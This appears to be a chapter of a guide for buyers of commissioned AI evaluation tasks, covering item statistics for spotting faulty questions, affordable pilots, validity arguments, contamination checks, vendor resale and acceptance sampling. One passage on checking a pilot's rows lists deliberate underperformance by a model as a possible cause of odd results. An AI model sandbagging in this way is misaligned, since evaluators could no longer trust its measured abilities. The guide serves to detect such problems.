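Truong and colleagues calculated three statistics for each question in nine benchmarks, using the results of 40 to 91 models from HELM, a public leaderboard. The statistics were the question's average correlation with the other questions, a coefficient that compares those correlations with what chance would produce, and the question's correlation with the total score. They first tried the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which the earlier clean-up had found to be faulty. All three found the faulty questions faster than simpler methods, such as measuring how much the models' results varied, but each missed different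 ones.

Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. Two medical professionals took the medical tests, for example, and a native speaker took the Thai one. In the best case they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50, or 84%. Some of the faults would be hard to find any other way:

- A GSM8K question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles and 4 ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself writes prices with cents. This was one of several grading problems on GSM8K, where the expert also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier clean-up had missed.
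- A safety prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote a story about actual birds got better scores.
- In the Thai test, scanning software had read the numeral for seven as the similar numeral for three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

The Stanford AI Lab points out in a summary of this work that grading faults are especially laborious to find by hand, because a reviewer has to read the models' responses as well as the question.

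The 84% is less impressive than it looks because faults were common in this data. Truong and colleagues also checked the first 100 GSM8K questions in order and found faults in about 30, nearly all of them in the grading. At that rate, an expert reading 50 GSM8K questions at random would have found about 15 faulty ones. The 84% also doesn't show how many faults lay outside the top 50. The statistics are a good way to decide what to read first, but a buyer can't treat the unflagged tasks as sound.

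When Truong and colleagues repeated the analysis with fewer models, or with models from fewer developers, experts confirmed a smaller share of the flags. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large ones, and updating the set every quarter.

### The signed isotonic R-squared

Hardy and colleagues developed another statistic for the same purpose. For each pair of questions, they find the rule that best predicts results on one from results on the other, requiring that a better result on the first never predicts a worse result on the second. The *isotonic R-squared* is the share of the variation in the second question's results that this rule explains. They make the value negative if the two questions are negatively related, then average each question's values over all its pairs. Reviewers check the questions with the lowest averages first.

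For two pass-or-fail tasks that are positively related, the value is the square of their ordinary correlation. The method is more useful with partial marks, where the relationship may rise without being a straight line. The published formula fits only rising rules, and for a negatively related pair of pass-or-fail tasks the best rising rule is flat, which gives a value of zero. A buyer who programs the method has to fit a falling rule to get a negative value. Tasks A and B in the matrix have a correlation of −0.77, so their signed value would be −0.60.

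Hardy and colleagues compared the statistic with older ones on three AI tests and on data from human tests, all with known bad questions. The table gives the probability that each statistic ranks a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, which would be 0.50 by chance.

| Statistic | School maths (MMLU) | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Human test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
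| Signed isotonic R-squared | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Average correlation with other questions | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Correlation with rest score | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Two-parameter discrimination | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Two-parameter difficulty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The new statistic was clearly better than the rest-score correlation on school maths and on the human test, and no better on the other two. It was also among the best of a large set of statistics when Hardy and colleagues cut the data down to 50 test takers and 200 questions. It takes seconds to compute, so a buyer who has the matrix may as well use it, but someone who only knows how to calculate correlations in a spreadsheet loses little by using the rest-score correlation instead.

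All these figures may be somewhat too high for the AI tests. The lists of bad questions came partly from Truong and colleagues, who used correlations to choose which questions their experts read. A fault that doesn't disturb the correlations was therefore less likely to be listed, and failing to detect an unlisted fault did not lower the figures.

### What a dozen models can show

Few buyers can run 60 models on expensive tasks, so it matters how much a smaller number can reveal. A standard approximation gives the margin of error. The buyer converts the correlation *r* to

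*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and converts the two results back. If a task has an observed correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.75 with 12 models. With 80 models it runs from 0.09 to 0.49. A dozen models therefore can't show whether such a task discriminates well, badly or in the wrong direction.

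A correlation of 0.3 is also fairly ordinary. It was the average for the Humanity's Last Exam questions that Sharma and colleagues analysed. Suppose a delivery has 90 sound tasks with a true correlation of 0.3 and 10 faulty ones with a true correlation of −0.3, and the buyer flags every task whose observed correlation is negative. The same approximation gives these results:

| Models in the pilot | Faulty tasks flagged, out of 10 | Sound tasks flagged, out of 90 | Share of flags that are justified |
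| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 22 | 26% |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 34% |
| 29 | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| 80 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 97% |

Running twelve models is still worthwhile, because an expert who reads the 24 flagged tasks will find about 8 faulty ones, compared with two or three in 24 tasks picked at random. But a buyer who deleted all the flagged tasks would also lose about 16 good ones. Faulty tasks will be harder to find in real deliveries, because many faults only weaken a task's correlation and don't reverse it.

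The approximation also assumes that the models are independent test takers. Models from one developer often share training data, and one may be a smaller or retrained version of another. In the extreme case, 12 models might be four groups of three near-copies. The buyer would then have, in effect, four test takers, and the interval around 0.3 would run from −0.93 to 0.98.

A large and varied pool of models reduces the effect of any one family. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a check of 122 models from 17 developers on 1,000 questions. Leaving out all the models from any one of the five largest developers hardly changed which questions were good at separating stronger models from weaker ones. The paper notes that this stability doesn't prove the models are independent, and a pool with two or three developers offers no such protection.

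A task can't separate models that all get the same result on it. Sharma and colleagues had to drop 85 of their initial 513 questions (17%) from the analysis because all 29 models failed them. The share may be higher among commissioned tasks, because a buyer who asks for tasks that current models can't solve is asking for tasks they all fail. A task that every model passes might still separate weaker models, but one that every model fails needs the solvability checks described earlier.

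### Sound tasks that look bad, and faulty ones that look good

A negative correlation can come from a second real ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks include several that reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and one, OR-Bench-Hard, that rewards it for answering harmless requests that sound harmful. Models that refuse a lot do well on the refusal tests and badly on OR-Bench-Hard. The correlation between ability on OR-Bench-Hard and ability on two of the refusal tests was between −0.67 and −0.77. If a vendor mixed 20 such harmless requests into 200 harmful ones, most of the 20 would look miskeyed even though all of them were keyed correctly.

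This is less of a danger on tests of skill. Truong and colleagues worked out that when a test draws on several abilities, the correlations between questions stay positive provided that no ability makes a model worse at any question and that models good at one thing tend to be good at the others. The first condition is plausible for skills, since knowing more law rarely makes a model worse at arithmetic. In the Humanity's Last Exam data, one general ability accounted for most of the pattern, and the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main components of the results. A task that correlates clearly negatively with the rest is therefore suspicious in a mathematics delivery, though it may be what the buyer wanted in a test of caution, tact or refusal.

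If a delivery mixes different kinds of work, the buyer can calculate the statistics within each kind, as Hardy and colleagues recommend. With enough AI systems, the buyer can also test whether two kinds belong in the same total score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, fits two Rasch models to a pair of benchmarks. One gives each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. If the second model fits clearly better, a single total score hides a difference between the two benchmarks.

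Someone still has to read the tasks to find out what the second dimension is. In one part of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning problems, each question asks which animal a character is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a statistical analysis that sorted 1,000 of these questions into three groups, which matched the answers. One group contained only "sheep", another was almost entirely "wolf", and the third was nearly all "mouse" and "cat". The scores depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, which has nothing to do with reasoning.

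Faulty tasks can also separate stronger models from weaker ones well. When Balepur and colleagues fitted curves to the results of ten models, questions with writing errors discriminated more strongly on average than questions without them, as did questions whose options gave the answer away. Questions available online discriminated less. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only ten models, but the result is plausible. A stronger model may be better at guessing what a badly worded question means, or at spotting the odd one out among the options. It may also be more likely to remember the unstated function name that a hidden test requires. In each case the task would rank the models correctly because of its flaw, so a task should be reviewed even if its correlation is high.

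### A pilot that a buyer can afford

The advice to use 60 to 80 models is realistic for short questions with a cheap grader, where each answer may cost only cents, but it often isn't for agent tasks. At the $4 per attempt mentioned earlier, running 80 models on 100 tasks would cost $32,000. Many of the 80 would also be too weak to finish any of the tasks, and the buyer can't learn which tasks are better from a model that fails them all.

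The institute with 100 coding tasks could run this smaller pilot:

1. It picks 12 models from at least six organisations and spaces them from weak to strong, using their published scores on another coding test. The spacing is essential. If the institute had tried Task A only on the four strongest models in the matrix, all four would have passed, and a good task would have looked useless.
2. It runs each model three times on every task and records the share of successes. That makes 3,600 attempts, or about $14,000.
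3. It marks technical failures as missing, not as wrong. Sharma and colleagues began with 37 models but kept only 29, because the rest had returned too few usable answers. Most of the gaps came from empty outputs and failed connections, which say nothing about a question's difficulty.
4. It calculates each task's difficulty and its correlation with the rest score, and sorts the tasks by correlation.
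5. Reviewers read the lowest quarter of the list and a few tasks from the top. Tasks that every model failed go to human testers first.
6. After repairs, it runs the changed tasks again and recalculates all the statistics.

Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck on each result. They are useful even with a model's randomness setting at zero, because the same service doesn't always return the same answer. But they don't increase the number of models tested. If the institute treated 12 models with five runs each as 60 rows, the interval around a correlation of 0.3 would appear to run from 0.05 to 0.51, when it is still about −0.33 to 0.75. The institute should average each model's runs first and count 12 rows.

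The buyer should also check that its 12 models are all different. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again from 16 entries in a catalogue of online models, two entries appeared to be the same model under different names. Services can also change the model behind a name without notice, so the buyer should finish all the runs within a short time and keep the raw answers.

The buyer should check the rows of the matrix, which show each model's results, as well as the columns. If a student failed easy questions and passed hard ones, an exam board would suspect cheating or carelessness. When a model does this in a pilot, the cause may be a broken tool, earlier exposure to some of the tasks, or deliberate underperformance. The buyer should find out which before using that model's results to judge the tasks.

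Recalculating after repairs matters because faulty tasks distort the rest scores too. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the faults were corrected and second afterwards. When a strong model has such a low total, sound questions that it answers correctly look worse than they are. If the buyer suspects many faults, it can instead correlate the results on each task with the models' scores on an established test of the same skill.

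People can't replace the models in these calculations. At four and a half hours per attempt and $100 an hour, matching the 106 responses per question in Hardy and colleagues' science pilot would cost nearly $48,000 for a single agent task. A tester who attempts only a few tasks also has no useful rest score. It is still worth paying a few people to try the tasks that every model failed, because their attempts can provide the success missing from the matrix. They can also try some tasks that only weak models passed, since people are less likely to share the strong models' mistakes.

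The pilot itself can leak the tasks. A buyer who sends them to a company's online model has shown them to that company, which may later train the model that the buyer wants to test. Several precautions reduce the risk:

- Run openly available models on the buyer's own computers wherever possible. They can fill most of the weaker and middle places in the pilot.
- Use online models only under a contract that forbids the provider to train on the inputs and limits how long it can store them.
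- Keep answer keys, reference solutions and hidden tests on a separate machine, so that they never enter a prompt or the agent's environment.
- Block internet access during the runs unless the task needs it, because an agent that searches the web may send parts of the task to a search engine.
- Keep a list of who received which tasks, and when.

The buyer can also hold back a random part of the delivery from every online model and pilot those tasks only on its own computers. This loses some precision, because the held-back tasks have no results from the strongest closed models, but it lets the buyer check for leaks later. If a new model does much better on the tasks sent to online models than on equally difficult held-back tasks, its developer may have trained on the tasks that were sent.

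## Does a high score support the capability claim?

Suppose the vendor has repaired or replaced every task that failed the earlier checks, and a new system then passes 82 of the institute's 100 tasks. The institute wants to announce that "this system can repair reported faults in unfamiliar software". The refund task now has the commission rule in its ticket and meets every requirement covered so far, but it doesn't support that claim. The booking server kept the cancellation fee because the hotel had wanted it to. The ticket asks for a new rule, so passing the task shows that a system can add a feature, not that it can repair a fault.

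The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a particular use, and they reject the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. For example, the same 82 passes could be good evidence that the system beats its predecessor at well-described coding jobs but poor evidence that it can repair faults. Under the Standards, a test's developer supplies evidence for the uses it intends, and anyone who wants to use the scores differently has to supply evidence for that use. A vendor whose tasks were meant for training may have no particular claim in mind, so the buyer has to supply the evidence.

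The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes the Standards together with the American Psychological Association (APA) and a body for testing specialists, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The latest edition on the official site is from 2014 (AERA, APA and NCME, *Open Access files*). A committee announced in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) is revising it. AERA and NCME held three joint sessions at their 2026 meetings to explain the proposed changes and collect comments. NCME (2026) scheduled one of these for 10 April.

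The Standards describe five kinds of evidence. For the repair claim, they would answer these questions:

- *Test content:* Do the tasks cover the faults that people report, and leave out other work such as new features?
- *Response processes:* Does the system find the cause by examining the code, or does it reach the repair some other way?
- *Internal structure:* Do the results reflect one ability, or are systems that are good at crashes bad at wrong calculations?
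- *Relations to other measures:* Do systems that score well here also do well on other repair tests and on real fault reports?
- *Consequences:* What happens when people act on the score? If companies stop reviewing repairs and lose customer data because the test had no tasks in which data could be lost, that counts against the interpretation.

A list like this doesn't tell a buyer which evidence to collect, and people tend to collect whatever is easiest. Kane (1990) made this complaint about an earlier edition of the Standards in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. For AI tests, the easiest evidence to collect is usually a correlation with other published benchmarks, and the hardest is performance on real work. Kane proposes writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the claim, then looking for evidence on each step, concentrating on the most doubtful ones.

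### What the claim means

Before writing out the reasoning, the institute has to decide what its sentence means. Almost every word in it needs a decision.

| Word | What the institute means by it | What that leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can | On the first attempt, within two hours, without human help | Succeeding once in many attempts |
| Repair | The reported case and closely related cases work, and nothing else breaks | Whether the maintainers would like the code |
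| Reported | A user describes what went wrong but not why | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Faults | The software does something its owner did not intend | New features, like the refund rule |
| Unfamiliar | The system has not trained on the code or the repair, and nobody explains the code to it | Software that it knows from training |

This table defines the construct, the ability that the test should measure. The third column is as useful as the second, because readers will otherwise fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Someone at a software company, for example, will probably take "repair" to mean a change that the maintainers would accept. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that also starts from the purpose of a test, with organisations building assessments around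 their own objectives.

### A blueprint for the order

A test blueprint lists the kinds of tasks a test needs and gives each a weight. For the repair claim, the institute could take a random sample of 400 recent fault reports from business software and have engineers sort them by type. Each type's share of the sample would be its weight. The table compares an invented blueprint with what the vendor delivered.

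| Kind of fault | Weight | Tasks delivered | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rule or calculation gives the wrong result | 30% | 50 | 45 |
| Unusual input causes a crash | 20% | 30 | 27 |
| Two programs exchange data wrongly | 25% | 10 | 5 |
| The fault appears only some of the time | 15% | 5 | 2 |
| A setting is wrong or a component is out of date | 10% | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 82 |

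The system passes 90% of the tasks in the first two rows and does much worse on the rest. Multiplying each row's pass rate by its weight gives

0.30 × 90% + 0.20 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.10 × 60% = 69.5%

The score falls from 82% to about 70% when each kind of fault is weighted by how often people report it. A wrong calculation is easy to reproduce in a container and easy to grade, while a fault that appears one time in twenty is neither. Unless the order fixes the number of tasks of each kind, even an honest vendor will tend to deliver more of the kinds that are easiest to build.

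Weighting the results afterwards is a poor substitute for commissioning the right mix of tasks. The 70% figure depends heavily on a few tasks in the last three rows, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. With 100 tasks in the planned proportions, the margin would be about 8 percentage points.

Frequency isn't always the right basis for the weights. If one fault in a hundred deletes customer records, the institute may want several such tasks, and it should report their results separately. A panel can vote on which kinds of work are essential, using the content validity ratio. The order should also set a minimum number of tasks for each feature that can appear in any row, such as a large project or a badly written report.

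### From the score to the claim, step by step

Kane gives the example of a college that uses an algebra test to decide whether new students take calculus or a remedial algebra course. This makes sense only if calculus depends on algebra, the test measures the algebra that calculus requires, and the pass mark is in the right place. The remedial course must also teach students what they lack, and students who pass the test must have little to gain from taking it, though people often leave these two assumptions unstated. The college could confirm everything about the test and still waste a year of its weaker students' time on a remedial course that doesn't help them.

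The reasoning for the repair claim has five steps. For each step, the institute should write down in advance an observation that would make it abandon that step.

| Step | What it assumes | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a pass to a repaired fault | The grader accepts only repairs that work | Engineers read 40 passing repairs and find that 10 leave a closely related case broken |
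| From these tasks to others of the same kinds | The 100 tasks are a fair sample | On 100 new tasks by other authors, the weighted score is 45% |
| From repaired faults to ability in unfamiliar software | The system worked out the repairs from the material it received | The system uses a fact that nobody gave it |
| From test tasks to real fault reports | Real reports are enough like the tasks | Engineers find that the system repaired only 6 of 20 reports from last month |
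| From ability to a decision, such as letting the system work without review | The benefits outweigh the harm from its mistakes | One repair in 50 damages customer data |

The grader trials described earlier mostly test the first step. For this claim, the fourth step is probably the most doubtful, so a buyer with little money left should spend it on testing that step. Strong evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence at another, so even a perfect grader wouldn't show whether real reports resemble the tasks.

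*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, applies a later version of Kane's approach to its own measure of capability. The paper fixed its tests in advance and reports a separate result for each step. The scoring step failed, and the step from the tested benchmarks to others remained unproven. The step to capability outside the tests passed. The step to using the index also passed, although the effect was in the opposite direction to the prediction. A vendor's statement that its tasks are "validated" would be far more useful if it likewise gave a result for each step, based on tests fixed in advance.

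The steps from a score to a capability claim can each be sound and still not support the claim together. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a case from legal research in which a benchmark and a study of the system in use are both sound but address different things. The institute could have the same problem, because its test measures a system working alone, while a study at a company might observe engineers who check every repair. Good results in both would not show how well the system works at that company when nobody checks its repairs.

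### What test makers usually leave out

Few published benchmarks come with this much reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. They were drawn from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and an AI model cut these to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed the final 445.

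Most of the papers (78%) defined what they wanted to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their tasks from data that was easy to get, and another 27% took some. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to appeared in 53%, a generous figure because it includes papers that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

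Test material chosen for convenience can limit the claim a score supports, and this limit is easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a version of kappa. The review also left out tests that companies released without publishing at a conference, so commissioned tests may be better or worse than these figures suggest.

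Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Applied to the repair test, they might read:

| Recommendation | What the institute could put in its order |
| --- | --- |
| Define what the test measures | The table of definitions |
| Measure only that | A separate check that the system can start the software and submit a change |
| Choose representative tasks | A fixed number of tasks for each kind of fault |
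| Explain any reuse of older material | The project, report and date behind each task |
| Prepare for contamination | Some tasks held back, and a marker text in every file that lets developers filter it out of training data |
| Use statistics to compare systems | A margin of error with every score |
| Analyse the errors | A list of failures sorted by cause |
| Justify the claim | The table of steps, with the evidence for each |

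Error analysis alone can show that an interpretation of the score is wrong. If most failures happen because the system can't install a component, the score mainly measures its ability to install components.

A test without validity evidence may still measure what its makers intended, although *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same shortage of evidence, calling many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K as an example and judged it generally valid for school mathematics, despite signs of contamination and no error analysis. They were more concerned about people reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. A buyer who has no evidence for a claim should treat it as unproven rather than false.

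### Reaching the answer by another route

The third step in the institute's reasoning fails if the system passes tasks without doing the work the claim describes. Four checks can reveal this.

One check is to withhold information the solver needs. Suppose a bug report reads "The city tax should be €3.40 a night since January, but guests still pay €2.90", and the new rate appears nowhere else. The buyer deletes the €3.40 and runs the task again. A system that works only from the material should ask for the rate or say that it is missing. If the system enters €3.40 anyway, it has memorized the original repair or found the figure in a file it shouldn't be able to read. Deleting the whole report is a less informative test, because a good programmer can sometimes find a fault by reading the code. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the buyer can remove the question and leave the options.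 A score well above 25% then means that the options reveal the answer.

Defective tasks sometimes provide this experiment by accident. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the information that a setting of that name might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. This information about the software's later history came from its training. The score alone would have made this look like a pass on a very hard task.

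Buyers should read transcripts of successes as well as failures, starting with any task that reviewers thought nobody could solve. A practical method is to list the facts a repair needs and find where in the transcript the system learned each one. Signs of recall in a transcript are strong evidence that the system relied on memory, but their absence is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a model can use a remembered fact without writing it down.

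Running trivial programs on the tasks is an easier check. A program that does nothing passes more than a third of τ-bench's airline tasks. For repair tasks, the buyer could write a script that undoes the latest change to the code. If the vendor made the tasks by adding bugs to working software and left the version history in place, the script will pass them all.

The remaining check compares the score with an independent measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two patterns to look for. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (*convergent validity*) and agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The second pattern is hard to find among AI models, because models that are strong at one thing tend to be strong at everything. If the repair test has a correlation of 0.90 with another repair test and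 0.88 with a history quiz, the 0.90 is hardly evidence that the test measures repair ability in particular. Comparing the score with performance on a sample of real fault reports is much more convincing, because nobody prepared those reports as a test.

### When the system has seen the task before

Contamination is a model's exposure to a task, its answer or closely related material before the test, usually during training. It especially threatens the repair claim because that claim includes the word "unfamiliar".

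OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to test whether they had memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original repair and the tests. It then spent 15 turns trying to elicit details of the task from the model, changing its approach as it went. One AI judge rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples the company published. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

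The published examples differ in what they prove. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini described the fault and gave the repair, a small change to the pattern that checks usernames. That is hard to explain unless it remembered the task or the repair. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Any good programmer would add a check for that, but the model also added a check for a missing password, which was in the original repair but not in the hint.

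Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that the original repair had deleted. Those lines were in the old public version of the software, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the repair. That is already too much exposure to support a claim about unfamiliar software, but it might not matter for a claim about repairing faults in general.

The experiment doesn't show how many of the 500 tasks each model had seen, or how many points this added to its score. Suppose a system has seen 20 out of 100 tasks, and solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its score will be 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60%, or 67%. Comparing this with its score on 100 fresh tasks would probably not reveal the extra seven points, because the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points.

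Comparing many models can reveal smaller effects. *The Price of Intelligence* looks for benchmarks that behave differently for models that could have seen them. If newer models do better on a benchmark than older models of the same overall capability, exposure is a possible reason. Six of the nine benchmarks it could test this way behaved differently depending on the models' release year. Developers may also have improved a particular skill by honest means, so such a result justifies a closer look but doesn't prove contamination.

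OpenAI recommends writing tasks privately and password-protecting any published test material. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But a privately written task can still be contaminated if the vendor writes a new ticket and new tests for an old open-source repair, because the answer is already on the internet. The buyer should ask when each repair became public and compare that date with each model's training cutoff.

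### Tasks that a vendor sells twice

A commissioned task can also reach a model's developer through the vendor. Barber and Denain found that vendors sell some tasks to a single customer and others to several laboratories. Customers can use the same tasks for training or testing, and vendors don't always know which, so a buyer of non-exclusive tasks may be testing a model on tasks it was trained on. Barber and Denain also found that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much. If non-exclusive tasks cost $500 each, 100 of them would cost $50,000, and 100 exclusive tasks would cost $200,000 to $250,000.

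This is hard to rule out because data vendors also sell to AI developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays reports from Forbes and ChinaTalk that American vendors supply Chinese laboratories, in some cases with training environments. According to Forbes, the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. These sales are not improper in themselves, but an evaluator that buys from a large vendor should assume that the developers it wants to test are also customers.

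Some of the reported practices are improper. 硅星人 cites claims that model makers in China buy questions to climb leaderboards. Z Finance describes "washing questions" (洗题) to raise a model's scores, which presumably means rewriting test questions so that they look new. These accounts come from a trade with many rivalries, and they don't show how common the practices are. Tasks can also leak without anyone selling them. 硅星人 reports that four terabytes of data leaked from Mercor and that Meta suspended its work with the company.

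An exclusive contract should cover more than exact copies. A vendor could keep its promise not to resell the refund task and sell another laboratory the same task with a car-hire firm in place of the hotel. The contract can require the vendor to:

- list everyone who has already received the task or a version of it;
- sell no variants, and no other tasks based on the same repair, until the buyer retires the test;
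- bind its freelancers to the same terms, since an author can sell an idea twice;
- report any leak within a few days.

A model may have trained on thousands of other tasks from the vendor that wrote the test. This can be legitimate, since people also learn to repair software by practicing. But the model may also have learned the vendor's habits, such as how it hints at the cause of a bug in its tickets or which edge cases it usually tests. Ordering part of the test from an unrelated vendor helps show whether the score depends on those habits. If the model passes 80% of the first vendor's tasks and 55% of equally difficult ones from the second, the capability claim should be based on the 55%.

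### Can narrow tasks support a broad claim?

Commissioned tasks have to be somewhat narrow, because a grader needs a definite result and every system needs the same starting point. People disagree about how much such tasks can show about messier work.

The case for broad claims is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *The Price of Intelligence* estimates models' capability from many benchmarks and finds that the estimate tracks two measures from outside the tests. Leaving out the six suspicious benchmarks barely changed the order of the estimates for 496 models (a correlation of 0.998). A collection of narrow and partly flawed tests can therefore still show which models are more capable in general. The paper also finds that capability rises with release date, but this is weaker support because the tests have had more time to end up in newer models' training data.

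Critics reply that broader claims need more evidence, which test makers rarely supply. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the first point, drawing on Kane's work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research by Meimandi and colleagues in which evaluations of AI agents systematically failed to support the productivity claims based on them. Scores on narrow tasks may also overstate what a system can do. To make a repair task gradable, its author removes vague reports, questions that only the customer can answer, and the decision about which fault to fix first. Those may be the parts of the job that systems handle worst.

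Both sides can be right, because they are largely defending different claims. The correlations support comparisons between systems. If one system passes 82% of the repair tasks and another passes 60%, the first is probably better at real repairs too. But a correlation can't show how many real reports either system would resolve. If every system's success rate were half as high on real work, the systems would still rank in the same order.

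"This system can repair reported faults" is a claim about a level of performance, so the institute has to test it on real reports. Even a sample of 20 reports would help. If engineers find that the system properly repaired 14 of them, the result is consistent with the weighted score of 70%, although the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. If it properly repaired only 6, the institute should drop the broad claim, however good the tasks are.

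Without that trial, the institute could still publish a narrower claim: "Given a clear report and the code, the system repaired about 70% of a representative mix of faults on its first attempt, in business software that it had probably not seen before." It should also remove "representative" if it skipped the blueprint, and "that it had probably not seen before" if it skipped the contamination checks.

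## How many tasks should be checked, and when should a delivery be refused?

The checks described so far differ greatly in cost. A buyer can run every reference solution in an afternoon and have AI models read every task for a few dollars, but an expert may need half a day to attempt one task without the answer. At four and a half hours per attempt and $100 an hour, one attempt at each of the institute's 100 tasks would cost $45,000. The institute can run the cheap checks on every task, run the expensive one on a sample, and use the sample to decide whether to accept the delivery. Factories that buy parts in bulk have long used this method, called *acceptance sampling*.

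### A sample and an acceptance number

A sampling plan consists of two numbers, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. The sample size, *n*, is the number of items the buyer inspects. The *acceptance number*, *c*, is the largest number of defective items in the sample at which the buyer still accepts the delivery. For example, the institute might draw 30 tasks at random and accept the delivery if no more than three are defective.

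Because the sample depends on luck, the buyer can refuse a good delivery or accept a bad one. Course notes from the University of Rhode Island call these the *producer's risk* and the *consumer's risk*. To calculate these risks, the buyer has to decide which defect rates count as good and bad. NIST, the US standards institute, describes two rates for this, an *acceptable quality level* at which the buyer should nearly always accept, and a higher *lot tolerance percent defective* at which the buyer should nearly always refuse. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a guide to statistical software, advises the buyer and the supplier to agree on both rates. In its example, the buyer accepts 95% of deliveries that are 1.5% defective and refuses 90% of those that are 10% defective.

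Those rates are probably too strict for evaluation tasks, since published audits have rarely found defects in fewer than 5%. Suppose the institute decides that 5 defective tasks out of 100 are acceptable and 20 are not. If *D* of the *N* delivered tasks are defective, the probability that a sample of *n* contains exactly *k* of them is

C(*D*, *k*) × C(*N* − *D*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. Adding up the results for every *k* from 0 to *c* gives the probability that the institute accepts. The table does this for three plans, assuming that reviewers recognise every defect they meet.

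| Plan | 2 defective of 100 | 5 defective | 10 defective | 20 defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check 10, allow none | 81% | 58% | 33% | 10% |
| Check 30, allow none | 49% | 16% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| Check 30, allow 3 | 100% | 97% | 65% | 8% |

If the institute allowed no defects in a sample of 30, it would refuse five out of six acceptable deliveries. With the same rule and a sample of 10, it would refuse two in five acceptable deliveries and accept a tenth of the bad ones. The third plan keeps both risks below 10%. Under that plan, the institute would accept about two-thirds of deliveries with 10 defective tasks, which fall between the two agreed rates.

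An accepted delivery can still contain defective tasks. If 10 of the 100 tasks are defective and the checked sample includes three of them, the vendor can replace those three, but the other seven will stay in the test. The buyer has to allow for the remaining defects when reporting scores.

The buyer should draw the sample itself, after the whole delivery has arrived. A vendor that knows which tasks the reviewers will read can take more care over those, and a "representative" sample chosen by the vendor may consist of its best work. The buyer should sample individual tasks rather than authors. If one careless freelancer wrote 10 of the 100 tasks, a random draw of 30 tasks will usually include about three of them, but a random draw of three authors out of ten will probably miss that freelancer. When the reviewers find a defect, the same author's other tasks are worth checking next.

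The right plan also depends on how often the buyer orders. An ASTM technical standard recommends plans that protect each delivery separately for occasional buyers, which most evaluators are. A regular buyer can adjust its plan to the supplier's record. Under the inspection standard that SQC Online describes, the buyer checks larger samples from a supplier with a poor history and uses a more lenient acceptance number for one with a good history. A separate rule determines when to stop inspecting altogether.

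### What a clean sample proves

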